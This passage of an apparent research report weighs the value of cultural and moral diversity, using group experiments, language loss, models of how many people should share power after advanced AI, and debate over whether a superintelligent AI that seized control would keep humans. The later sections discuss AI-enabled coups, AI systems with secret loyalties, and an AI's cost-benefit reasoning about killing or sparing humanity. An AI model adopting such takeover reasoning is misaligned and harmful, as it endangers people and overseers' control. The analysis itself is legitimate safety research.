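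Johar adds that nobody can list all the possible futures, so the harm from losing them is effectively infinite. This argument cannot help anyone choose between two projects. Building a dam and leaving the river alone each close off different futures, and if both losses are infinite, neither is worse. Some futures are also terrible, so closing them off would be a gain. The test of whether a society can absorb shocks is more useful, since people can at least measure its water, soil and food supplies.

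### What partly separated groups find

Derex and Boyd (2016) tested the effect of separation on small groups in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*. They had 144 students play a computer game that involved combining ingredients, three at a time, to make a remedy for a virus. Two lines of development started from the same six ingredients. To get beyond the third stage, a group had to complete that stage on both lines and combine the results.

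The students played in 24 groups of six, and each had 72 turns. In half the groups, everyone saw everyone else's results after every turn. In the other half, players worked in pairs for the first 36 turns (about 18 minutes), then took turns visiting other pairs.

| Third-stage discovery | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Line A | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Line B | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
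| Both lines | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The fully connected groups did better at first. But their players copied successful remedies so readily that each group settled on one line of remedies, and on average a group had found its best remedy by turn 35. All seven successes came from partly connected groups, which would happen only about once in 440 experiments if separation made no difference. The size of the effect is less certain. None of the 12 fully connected groups succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in five.

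In three of the partly connected groups, all three pairs happened to follow the same line, so separating them produced no variety to combine. This is about what chance would produce, since three tossed coins all land the same way a quarter of the time. Six separate pairs would all follow the same line only about 3 percent of the time.

In 2012 an experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had found the opposite. They asked groups to search a map for the most rewarding spot, and the better-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd explain that players could reach any spot on the map in one move, so a group stuck in a poor place could easily leave it. In Derex and Boyd's game, as in much of technology, each discovery depended on earlier ones.

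*Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) explores the trade-off in a computer model of 600 people. They lived in one group or in 5, 10 or 60 smaller ones, with occasional visits between groups. People could improve a skill only if they already knew enough other skills. The table shows which arrangement produced the most complex skills.

| How much innovation depends on variety | Skills needed to improve on a level-5 skill | Best arrangement |
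|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5 | One group of 600 |
| Weakly | 8 | 5 groups of 120 |
| Strongly | 13 | 10 groups of 60 |

The 60 groups of ten never did best, because small groups lose difficult skills. In the model, a learner has a 20 percent chance of error at each level of a skill, so he or she copies a ten-level skill perfectly only 11 percent of the time. The chance that every learner fails is 32 percent in a group of ten and about 0.1 percent in a group of 60. More frequent visits between groups reduced the benefit of separation, because the groups became alike before they had invented anything different.

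Some evidence from real societies also favours large, connected populations. In 2010 Kline and Boyd compared fishing tools in ten Pacific island societies and found 13 kinds on Malekula, which had about 1,100 people, and 71 in Hawaii, which had about 275,000. Other field studies have found no link between population size and the variety of tools. Derex and colleagues call the field results mixed but say that the advantage of larger groups is well supported by laboratory experiments.

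These findings apply only in a limited way to fundamental values. In the game, every remedy had a score and every player wanted a higher one, which corresponds to t = 1 in the bell-curve model. A fishing tool almost has a score too, since anyone who wants fish can see which tool catches more. Societies that disagree about religion or the family have no common score, so the visits that helped the students might only lead to an argument. The experiments support keeping several research traditions or engineering approaches partly separate, but they cannot show how many moral traditions the world needs.

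### Counting lost languages

Languages are easier to count than cultures. Nearly half of the roughly 7,000 languages people speak are endangered. Lindell Bromham and colleagues studied 6,511 languages in *Global predictors of language endangerment and the future of linguistic diversity* (2022) and estimated that the world could lose more than 1,500 by the end of the century. Contact with other languages did not in itself put a language at risk. Languages were more endangered where there were more roads and where people spent longer at school. If those links are causal, a community may be able to keep its language without cutting itself off, for instance by using it in schools.

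Some knowledge disappears with a language. In 2021 Rodrigo Cámara-Leret and Jordi Bascompte examined 12,495 medicinal uses of plants in North America, north-west Amazonia and New Guinea, and found that more than 75 percent of the uses were each known in only one language. A drug company could use such knowledge to choose which plants to test first, though a list of uses does not show how many of the remedies work. The number of languages is a poor measure of variety in values, because people can change their language and keep their religion, or the reverse.

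### What separation costs

Hanson admits that breaking the world into many small, insular groups would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation. Bringing back war, poverty and disease would restore selection but do what Hanson calls severe harm. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* finds all the gentler remedies it considers blocked. Voters would not pay to create new cults, national laws now govern much of what local communities once decided, and past attempts by governments to engineer culture have mostly failed, sometimes terribly.

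Having more societies also creates more possible conflicts. Ten societies make 45 pairs that could fight each other, and 200 make 19,900, while the expected result of the best society rises only from 1.54 to 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. Possible conflicts therefore grow much faster than the benefits of variety, although the comparison exaggerates the danger because most pairs would never have a reason to fight. Differences in values may make conflict more likely. Jackson and Medvedev note that Russia has presented its war in Ukraine as a war against Western values, but they did not measure whether diverging values cause wars.

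Separation can also protect harmful practices. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, partly because a girl with unbound feet might not find a husband. Selection did not end the custom, since a community can cripple half its members and still grow. The political scientist Gerry Mackie has described how reformers largely ended it within a generation. They told people that the rest of the world did not bind feet, and persuaded families to pledge together not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Reformers in a sealed society could not have used the first method.

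Mill's condition that experiments should not injure others is hardest to meet for children, who do not choose the community they grow up in. Letting them leave as adults would protect them somewhat, but a community that depends on isolation to stay different might not last if they could leave.

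## How many people should share control of the future

Separate societies can keep different values alive only while someone in each has the power to act on those values. Advanced AI could leave far fewer people with that power. Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers*, a post for an OpenAI blog, that rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people: soldiers and police to enforce orders, officials to run the state, and workers to fund it. If machines could do these jobs, a ruler could govern without most people's consent. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three things that would help a small group seize power: an AI workforce loyal only to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most capable systems.

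Torges (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, estimates a chance of about 23 percent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people in charge of it intend. Most of the risk involves a head of government, such as an autocrat whose country overtakes the democracies in AI, or an elected leader who teams up with a leading AI company. The figures are gut estimates, partly combined in a simple model.

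Such a seizure of power would be unfair and probably illegal, and it would tend to favour ruthless people. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) leaves these objections aside and considers only the loss of moral variety. It estimates that about 10,000 to 1 million "powerholders" should share power if the sole aim is a future close to the best possible, provided they differ from each other as much as randomly chosen living people do. The range comes from several simple models with guessed inputs. The paper's author thinks the best number is probably higher, because of considerations the models leave out.

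### The chance of including someone with the right values

The main model begins with an auction of the universe's resources, after AI has made space settlement possible. Some powerholders are "bodhisattvas", a Buddhist term for people who devote themselves to the good of others. They want to fill as much of the universe as they can with flourishing beings of many kinds, which is the correct goal by assumption. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as copies of themselves or untouched wilderness. Everyone else is an "easygoer", who wants a pleasant life in the Milky Way and doesn't much care what happens beyond it. Easygoers bid up prices nearby but leave distant galaxies cheap, and the bodhisattvas and rivals divide those galaxies between them. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals of equal wealth, the share of the future's possible value that is achieved is B/(B + R).

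The expected share follows from these assumptions. Suppose each powerholder has a probability p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival, independently of the others. Anyone who wants the distant galaxies is then a bodhisattva with probability p/(p + q), so this is the average share that bodhisattvas get whenever at least one person wants them. Among N powerholders, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ. The expected share of the possible value is therefore

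p/(p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)ᴺ].

If bodhisattvas and rivals are each 1 in 10,000 people, this comes to 0.0001 for a single dictator, 0.09 for 1,000 powerholders and 0.43 for 10,000, and it levels off at 0.5. Adding people helps at first because each added person might be a bodhisattva. Once the group contains several bodhisattvas and rivals, adding more people makes the split between them more predictable but doesn't change the average.

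The value of p is the product of three guesses. Forethought supposes that 0.1 to 50 percent of people are committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing good, that 10 to 50 percent of those would reflect on their values in the right way, and that 1 to 100 percent of those would start from the right intuitions. This puts p between 1 in a million and 1 in 4. If rivals are as common as bodhisattvas, ten powerholders would be enough if p is 1 in 4, but even a million would achieve only 0.43 if p is 1 in a million. If p is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude in this range, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders adds about 0.09, until the gains run out at around a million.

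### One person who could ruin everything

A larger group is also more likely to include a "destroyer", someone who might start a wasteful race to grab space or threaten to trigger vacuum decay. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. In the extended model, a single destroyer reduces the value of the future to zero.

Let d be the probability that a given powerholder is a destroyer, and let s = p + q. The future has value only if the group contains no destroyer and at least one bodhisattva. When the rates are small, the expected share is close to

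(p/s) × [e^(−dN) − e^(−(s + d)N)].

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best number of powerholders:

N = ln((s + d)/d)/s.

The table shows this number for several rates, with bodhisattvas and rivals equally common.

| Destroyers | Bodhisattvas and rivals each 1 in 100 | Each 1 in 10,000 | Each 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 270 | 5,500 | 9,900 |
| 1 in a million | 500 | 27,000 | 550,000 |
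| 1 in 100 million | 730 | 50,000 | 2.7 million |

In the middle column, making destroyers 10,000 times rarer raises the best number only ninefold. Changing s matters much more, because the best number is almost inversely proportional to s as long as destroyers are far rarer than the other two types, and the guesses for p alone span a factor of 250,000.

Forethought guesses that between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 people are destroyers, with every order of magnitude equally likely, and calls this a wild guess. The table below gives the expected shares if we treat p the same way and set q equal to p. The last column assumes only a 10 percent chance that a lone destroyer could succeed.

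| Powerholders | No destroyers | One destroyer ruins everything | 10% chance that one could |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 25 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 20,000 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 1 million | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 100 million | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

If a single destroyer is certain to succeed, the best number of people to share control is just under 20,000, in line with Forethought's estimate of about 10,000. But Forethought thinks a destroyer is rather unlikely to succeed, because other powerholders would foresee the danger and could refuse to let anyone leave the solar system without a verifiable commitment. If the chance of success is 10 percent, the best number rises to about a million, and sharing power among everyone alive is only slightly worse.

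In all three columns, 20,000 powerholders would do about three times as well as 25. The columns differ on whether billions would do worse than thousands, which depends on whether one person could destroy everything, and nobody knows that. The model is therefore a much better argument against a coup than for restricting who can vote. Forethought also concludes that, from this point of view, preventing coups by small groups matters more than preventing the broader concentration of power that comes from rising wealth inequality.

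### Paying together for what everyone values a little

Easygoers may not stay easygoing once they have everything they want nearby. They may turn to desires they can't satisfy, and these need not be altruistic. Someone might want another thousand copies of themselves, or galaxies as collector's items. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a rough guess that if 1 person in 10,000 is an altruist, altruists will make up only 10 in 10,000 of the people whose desires keep growing with their resources. About a tenth of all powerholders would then be rivals. In the formula, the expected share would level off at 0.001 after about thirty people, and adding more people would not raise it.

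Diversity can still help in that case if people with conflicting goals also share a weaker one. Paul Christiano uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want for moral reasons but nobody wants enough to pay for alone. His example in *Moral public goods* is a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles, where each noble is as rich as 10,000 peasants. A coin does 10,000 times as much good for a peasant as for a noble, but each noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself. Giving away a coin is therefore worth only a hundredth of what it costs him, so no noble would give voluntarily. If a tax makes all thousand nobles give a coin, each still loses only one coin, but the peasants' total gain is worth ten times that to him, so every noble would vote for the tax.

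The same reasoning gives the number of powerholders needed. Suppose each person values spending on their own project at 1 per unit and spending on the shared good at m. Someone who switches one unit alone loses 1 and gains m. If all N people switch one unit together, each loses 1 and gains Nm, so everyone benefits only if N is at least 1/m. Forethought guesses that m lies between one in a million and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Under that guess, ten people would benefit from switching together for a sixth of possible shared goods, a thousand people for half, and a million people for all of them.

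Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) is less sure that a million is enough. It says it is somewhat plausible that people will value their own projects a few billion times as much as shared ones. In its main example, people divide $100 trillion between everyday needs, simulations of themselves and a shared good, valuing the simulations 5 billion times as much as the shared good. The diversity model treats such ratios as less plausible, partly because such a weak preference for shared projects may be no different from having none.

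| Who decides | Everyday needs | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | nearly $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people without an agreement | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people with an agreement | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Spreading power out helps the shared good here only if people also agree to act together. Under such an agreement, each dollar that one person gives up brings $10 billion of spending on the shared good.

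Getting an agreement is the hard part, because everyone would rather let others contribute. In an assurance contract, people promise to contribute only if enough others do. Forethought modelled a population of 100 million in which 90 percent must sign. If people value the shared good at 0.1 percent of their own projects, the contract succeeds 99 percent of the time. At 0.001 percent, it succeeds only 0.001 percent of the time, even though each signatory would get $900 of benefit for $1. People might even alter their own minds to stop wanting the shared good, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore favours wide power combined with a government that can tax people for goods they vote for. Millions of independent states, or a society in which owners have total control of their resources, would be diverse but wouldn't get the benefit of that diversity.

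The result also depends on people's preferences. If everyone wants exactly one unit of private luxury and spends the rest on the shared good, then out of 1,000 units a dictator would spend 999 on the shared good, while 100 people would together spend 900. People may instead give away a fixed fraction of their income, however much good the money would do, in which case making the shared good cheaper would not change how much they give. There is some evidence for this. Forethought estimates that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or around 6 percent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 percent return.

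Readers of Christiano's post doubted that his nobles resemble real people, and two of their objections suggest that observed generosity is a poor guide to m. One reader pointed out that altruism is unevenly spread, so a society with enough sympathy to vote for the tax would probably contain some people who already give without it. Another thought that if people wanted to end world poverty, governments would work together on aid as they do on pollution or arms control. This reader suspected that donors mainly want to see themselves as good, but later admitted forgetting the World Bank and learned from another reader that there is an international target for aid spending.

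The value of joint funding also depends on which goods people choose to fund. They might agree to punish wrongdoers excessively, or to leave most of space empty. They might also prefer an agreement among fewer people. Someone who values national glory 100 times as much as a universal good would do better to cooperate with a billion fellow citizens than with all 10 billion people on Earth.

One proposal, evidential cooperation in large worlds, would make the number of powerholders almost irrelevant. It starts from the idea that reality may contain vast numbers of distant beings who reason much as we do. If I fund something that we would all value, that is evidence that they are doing the same, even though I can't influence them. A dictator who accepted this would have a strong reason to fund widely valued goods, even without an agreement with anyone else on Earth. But the argument depends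 on a disputed theory of rational choice and on how many such beings exist, so it would be unwise to count on a dictator accepting it.

### Disagreement among equals

Powerholders may also change each other's minds. Someone who took over the world alone might be surrounded by yes-men and flattering AI systems that never raised a serious objection. A few powerful people who disagreed could challenge each other, since none would depend on another's favour. Forethought expects most of this benefit to come from going from one powerholder to between ten and a hundred, or from one ideologically uniform group to several. For example, a government and an AI company that seized power together might argue more than either would alone. The benefit disappears if the powerholders avoid each other and talk only to friends and AI assistants who agree with them.

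Sharing control among more people helps if a rare moral view contains an insight that everyone else has missed, because someone with that view is more likely to be included. For instance, most people might care mainly about conscious experience when something quite different also matters. A powerholder with the rare view could use AI to develop the best case for it and try to persuade the others. People without power could do this too, but they might lack the computing resources, and powerholders might not listen.

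A curious powerholder might make such champions unnecessary. Forethought imagines "superreflectors", who tell their AI systems to work out the strongest version of every known system of values and to invent millions of new ones. It guesses that between 1 in 10 and 1 in 10,000 people would do this. If the share is 1 in 10, a group of ten powerholders has a 65 percent chance of including a superreflector. If it is 1 in 10,000, the group needs about 10,000 people for a similar chance. Adding more powerholders beyond that would improve the quality of reflection little. This estimate assumes that others would take the superreflector's discoveries seriously, but many people don't want to hear arguments against their own values.

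### Powerholders who are not a random sample

All these estimates assume that the people sharing power are drawn at random from the whole world. A small group that seized power would more likely consist of colleagues with similar backgrounds. If 10,000 powerholders belonged to 100 close-knit groups, each with a single set of values, they would count as only 100 independent people. With bodhisattvas and rivals each at 1 in 10,000, the expected share would then fall from 0.43 to 0.01. Forethought considers this a serious limitation for small groups, and a lesser one where power is spread widely, for example among everyone who owns capital.

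Powerholders may also have worse values than other people. If they are a tenth as likely to be bodhisattvas, and rivals stay as common as before, the share levels off at 0.09 instead of 0.5. Adding more powerholders from the same pool can't fix this, so how people acquire power may matter more than how many people hold it.

The model assumes that the correct values are linear in resources, so twice as many galaxies are twice as good. If each additional galaxy adds less value than the last, sharing power looks better. Suppose the value of the future is the square root of the bodhisattvas' share. An even chance of getting everything or nothing is then worth 0.5 on average, while a guaranteed half is worth 0.71. A larger group makes a share close to the average more likely, so adding people still helps after the gains in the linear model have levelled off.

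The case for sharing the galaxies also depends on powerholders trading peacefully. Forethought warns that they could use threats. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources. The more people there are with different values, the more such threats are possible, and the harm from carrying out even a few could outweigh a great deal of good, especially if suffering counts for more than happiness. A majority could also ban something that a minority considers the most valuable thing there is. The model's destroyers and rivals don't cover either case.

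### If nobody's values are correct

The model works only if one set of values is correct. If everyone who thought long enough would reach those values and act on them, diversity would be unnecessary and a dictator would be enough. A surprising number of people who read drafts of *Convergence and Compromise* took this view. The essay argues that present agreement is weak evidence for it, because people have hardly begun to reflect. Two walkers who set out from the same spot are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Many people would also refuse to follow their conclusions if these seemed strange or required sacrifices.

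Reflection might not lead everyone to the same values. *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* imagines a superintelligent Taoist and a superintelligent Confucian who each examine themselves and the world and decide to keep their own values. If they would create different futures, how good the future looks to anyone else depends on which of them shapes it. In Forethought's model, the correct values are those the author would endorse after reflection, so p is the share of people who would come to agree with whoever is using the model.

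The best number of powerholders in the formula depends only on s and d. A rival who applied the same model to their own goal would replace p with the share of people who have that goal, but s would stay the same. Bodhisattvas and rivals would therefore choose the same number, even though they hoped for different outcomes. They would agree only while nobody knew who would get power, because anyone who expected to be the dictator would prefer a group of one.

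### The older case for moral variety

Philosophers have defended moral diversity without trying to quantify it. Rorty (1992), in *The Advantages of Moral Diversity*, argues that people are better off living among others with different priorities, as long as shared principles and habits limit conflict. Nguyen and Bailey (2025), in *Outline of “Moral Diversity and the Division of Moral Labor”*, compare a fierce campaigner for justice with a kind and sympathetic friend. A society with both may find right answers more often and get more done.

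In *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reports another part of Bailey and Nguyen's case, which resembles Mill's argument for experiments of living. They argue that unusual moral views will mostly be mistaken, but a few may turn out to be real advances, as early opposition to slavery did. The title refers to a different claim, that diversity is good for its own sake.

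The slavery example resembles Forethought's champions of rare values, but most early abolitionists had little power. They succeeded by persuading other people, which requires freedom to speak and an audience willing to change its mind. A world with a million powerholders and strict censorship might have fewer such advances than one with a thousand powerholders and open debate. Rorty's argument also makes the trades in the model look more achievable. He thinks some principles are best left ambiguous so that people can work together for different reasons. A bodhisattva and a rival might agree on how to divide a galaxy even though they will never agree about its purpose.

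## Whether a superintelligent AI would have reason to keep humans

This report has so far assumed that people will choose the future, even if only a few of them do. If a superintelligent AI took control instead, human survival would depend on the AI's goals. Some writers have tried to show, partly on grounds of option value and diversity, that such an AI would have reason to keep humanity even if it did not care about us.

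### Letters to a superintelligence

Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017) gives a future AI a list of reasons to spare humanity. Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) developed the idea in an open letter, *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*. They assume that the AI will neither love nor hate people but could use their atoms for something else.

The option-value argument for keeping humans is that an AI planning to turn whole planets into computers should expect to learn far more than it knows now, and it might discover a use for humans. Bringing humanity back after destroying it would probably take a lot of resources, so keeping it might take fewer. On this argument, an AI determined to destroy humanity anyway should first make sure that it could bring people back.

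Much of the letter relies on other arguments. Sparing humans might persuade other AIs, or aliens, that the AI is a trustworthy trading partner. The AI might also be inside a simulation that tests its behaviour. These arguments do not depend on option value, because they would apply even if the AI had nothing left to learn about humans. The letter's moral argument partly depends on option value, because the AI might later discover a universal morality that values human life. But that would help only if the AI acted on the discovery.

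Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter, extending the option-value argument to all life on Earth and adding an argument from diversity. Human thinking may differ from the AI's and complement it, so the AI might benefit from keeping "a diversity of cognitive approaches". Only a few people in several billion need to produce startlingly new ideas, because the rest sustain the civilization that makes those ideas possible. Humans are also a real example of an evolved intelligent species, and this could help the AI understand others it meets. Chakrabarti asks only for a delay, perhaps of hundreds of years.

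One reader of the 2023 letter replied in the role of an AI with no interest in humans, saying it would keep them while it was unsure of its strategy but would not stay unsure for long. This is a serious problem for the option-value argument. Quasi-option value comes from what a planner still has to learn, so the faster the AI learns, the sooner it loses this reason to keep humans.

The comparison of costs also leaves out a probability. An AI that destroyed humanity would pay to bring it back only if it turned out to need it. If keeping humans costs C, bringing them back costs R, and the AI has a probability p of wanting them back, keeping them is cheaper only if

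C < pR.

If the chance that the AI will later need humans is 1 in 1,000, keeping them is worthwhile on these grounds only if bringing them back would take more than 1,000 times the resources. Beyman (2023), in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence: Reasons Not to Preserve Humanity*, objects that Miller and colleagues give no arithmetic for this comparison.

### Humanity as a source of new information

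A related argument is that humanity is a rare store of complexity that no computer has simulated. It rests on the idea that learning is a form of compression, in which a mind finds short patterns that account for a lot of detail. Running a simulation only works out the consequences of patterns the AI already has, so the AI needs detail from outside to learn something new. Most of the universe is empty space, gas and rock, and human civilization is the richest known source of detail.

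Even an AI that wanted only to make paperclips could have a reason to keep humans. It might one day meet a rival AI spreading from another part of the universe, and any pattern it had learned from human civilization might help it win. Interfering with people would contaminate the data, so the AI would leave them alone.

The argument that an AI would keep humans as a source of new information is weaker if the AI can learn a lot from simulation. Chess programs became far stronger than any person by playing against themselves, although the rules of chess already determine which moves are best, so most of the work of learning can be working out the consequences of what one already knows. A free and happy society is also unlikely to be the best source of novelty. An AI might learn more from people it forced to invent things, from a species it had engineered, or from a machine designed to behave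 chaotically. A defender of the argument replied that such interference would spoil the data, as training a language model on its own output does. That is a reason to leave some people undisturbed, but a small sample might be enough.

### Cheaper substitutes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answer arguments of this kind in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that even a superintelligence might benefit from varied perspectives, but argue that it could get more variety by designing many kinds of AI mind, which would also use less energy than people. They note that a person and a chess program working together now play worse than the program alone, and that doctors who use AI to diagnose patients often do worse than the AI by itself.

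Chess and diagnosis are poor tests of the value of variety, because each has a clear measure of success and the AI is already good at it. The diversity argument is stronger for mistakes the AI cannot detect. If one AI designed all the other minds, they might share its blind spots, which would be a common-cause failure. Human minds evolved separately, but an AI trained on human writing might share many human blind spots too, and Chakrabarti emphasises how much AI and humans have in common. An AI that wanted independent minds could also let some evolve in a simulation.

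*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, on the same website, gives the example of an AI that values symmetry. Humans are roughly symmetrical and make symmetrical things such as car wheels, but the AI could rearrange their atoms into something more symmetrical, or into factories that make better wheels. Even if the AI needed humans specifically, it could clone the most symmetrical person and store the copies using as few resources as possible. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same objection to the plan of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to build an AI that cares above all about truth and curiosity, arguing that people alive today would not be the most efficient source of truths.

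They compare this with chickens, which survive in enormous numbers because people have no better way to make eggs. Many of those chickens live in terrible conditions. Convincing an AI that humans are useful could therefore be worse than failing to convince it. One reader of the 2023 letter feared that it might reduce the risk of extinction by increasing the risk of lives not worth living.

Keeping samples or records would take even fewer resources. Beyman notes that people can conserve three-toed sloths without supporting a billion of them, and suggests that a few thousand humans in a space habitat would preserve the same option as 8 billion on Earth. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that an AI interested in its own history could preserve people's brains "in amber" or record the arrangement of their atoms in a file. In the most plausible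 story they know in which humanity continues, an AI keeps such records and sells a copy to aliens, who then run digital humans in a kind of zoo.

A human genome takes up about 750 megabytes, so the genomes of all 8 billion people would fill about 6 billion gigabytes, and much less after compression because people's DNA is so similar. An AI could store these genomes with everything on the internet and try to restart humanity later. It would lose skills and memories that nobody had recorded, and whatever people would have done in the meantime. But Miller and colleagues ask in their letter that the AI be able to bring people back, which suggests they think a record could preserve much of the option.

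### What sparing Earth would cost

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, leaving Earth dark unless it left a gap. The share of sunlight that Earth receives is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere at its distance from the Sun. With r for Earth's radius and d for the distance, this is

πr²/(4πd²) = (r/2d)².

Earth has a radius of about 6.4 million metres and is about 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or less than half a billionth.

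Some people conclude that an AI would leave Earth alone because it would hardly notice the loss of the sunlight that reaches us. Yudkowsky replies, in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), that this fraction of the Sun's output corresponds to $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and that Arnault will not send $77 to everyone who would like it. He could easily afford any one such gift, but he needs a reason to make it. An AI with no interest in Earth would take the sunlight, however small the gain, because it would get a little more energy and lose nothing it cared about.

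The possibility of trade does not automatically give a superintelligent AI a reason to keep humans. Humans might have something worth more to the AI than the sunlight they use, but the AI would not give up that sunlight if it could get the same thing elsewhere with fewer resources. Yudkowsky compares humans to horses, whose work was still worth something after cars arrived, but not always enough to pay for their hay.

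Keeping Earth habitable for humans might set an AI back more by slowing its expansion into space than by using sunlight. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes much more, but an AI could probably find a more efficient way to feed them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) estimates that keeping humans alive would delay the expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. The AI would probably give up less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach by preserving Earth, and perhaps a trillionth by keeping people only as digital copies of their minds.

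These estimates apply to a patient AI with no serious rivals. If several AIs were racing to claim resources, one that was delayed a month by sparing Earth might lose 1 percent of everything it could win. That is ten million times the estimated loss of a billionth.

### When the option would be worth keeping

An AI that does not care about humans would compare keeping them with doing nothing and with the cheapest good substitute. It would not need to be curious to do this. As *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* explains, a mind can estimate how useful new information would be without taking any delight in discovery. Let V be the value to the AI of the option it keeps by preserving humanity on Earth, and C the cost. For the substitute, call these Vₛ and Cₛ. The AI has reason to preserve humanity only if

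V − C > max(0, Vₛ − Cₛ).

The left-hand side is the option's value minus its cost. It must be greater than zero, or the AI would do better without humans, and it must also be greater than the net value of the substitute. Miller and colleagues argue mainly that V is greater than C, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that the AI could find a better substitute.

Suppose preserving Earth takes a billionth of the AI's resources and uploads take a trillionth. The table shows how much the option would have to be worth, as a share of those resources.

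| Share of the option's value that uploads keep | Value needed to justify preserving Earth |
|---|---|
| None | 1 billionth |
| 50% | 2 billionths |
| 90% | 10 billionths |
| 99% | 100 billionths |
| 99.9% | 1 millionth |
| 100% or more | no value is enough |

Even a threshold of a millionth of the AI's resources is low, since a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a use worth a thousandth of them would meet it. The option-value argument could succeed if living people on Earth offered even slightly more than their uploaded copies. But the copies might well be more useful, because an AI could run thousands of them at once and repeat the same experiment on each. In that case, no value of V would justify preserving Earth. Nobody has any evidence from which to estimate V, although estimates of the resources needed to preserve Earth have some basis in physics and astronomy.

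Humans could also be dangerous to the AI. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares (2023) argues that people who had built one superintelligence might build another, and that taking them apart would be easier than guarding against this. Paul Christiano disagrees in a reply, where he thinks even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of humans causing it serious trouble much lower than one in a billion. If he is right, the danger adds little to C for an AI firmly in control, though it could matter a great deal to a weaker one still fighting for power.

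### A little concern for humans

An AI that cared about people for their own sake would have reason to keep them even if the option had no value. Christiano estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, so even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would willingly spend far more than that to protect the environment or to respect gods they do not believe in.

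Soares thinks that making a superintelligence care even slightly about humans, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. The AI might care about something similar to humans and replace us with a version it preferred, just as people who love nature might redesign it to stop wild animals from suffering.

Redwood Research estimates a chance of about 85 percent that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20 percent chance that a small motive would not be enough. Together, these give a chance of about 70 percent that a small motive exists and is enough. The motive could come from the AI's own preferences or from a deal with someone else who cared. Allowing for other causes of death, such as the takeover itself, Redwood Research estimates a 25 percent chance of extinction after a takeover, with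 about half of all people dying on average. A reader who accepted the outline of the argument could not put the chance of even a little concern above 10 to 15 percent, and the gap between this and the 85 percent estimate shows how little evidence there is.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (Nesov, 2025) argues that slight concern for humans among AIs would probably save humanity without giving it any control over the future. Nesov compares this with how people might treat a civilization of intelligent octopuses, which they would probably not let die out if saving it were safe and took very few resources. Humans could live well on their small allocation, but AIs would take almost all of the roughly 4 billion galaxies within reach. Nesov also argues that people mistreat chickens because they want something from them, whereas an advanced AI would want nothing from us. On this view,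 humans could be safer if they are of no use to the AI, provided it cares about them a little.

Preserving Earth might take a billionth of the AI's resources, while giving humans a tenth of everything would take a hundred million times as much. An AI that cared enough to give up any amount in between could save humanity and still keep nearly everything for itself. This wide range suggests the outcome is less fragile than one of Nesov's readers claimed. The reader argued that slightly less concern would lead to extinction and slightly more would give humans a real share of power.

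Slight concern for humanity would also not protect everyone alive today. An AI willing to devote very few resources to humans could let everyone die, then restart humanity from genetic data and archives when this became convenient.

### Preserving Earth and transforming the rest

*Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022) considers what people should ask for if they could control such powerful technology. Like Bostrom, Baum and Owe imagine a genie, but theirs cannot do its own moral reasoning. If asked to create as much value as it can, it might replace humans with beings that are better in every morally relevant way. They propose a compromise in which the genie preserves Earth and its surroundings for humans and other existing life, and rearranges the rest of the accessible universe to produce as much moral value as possible.

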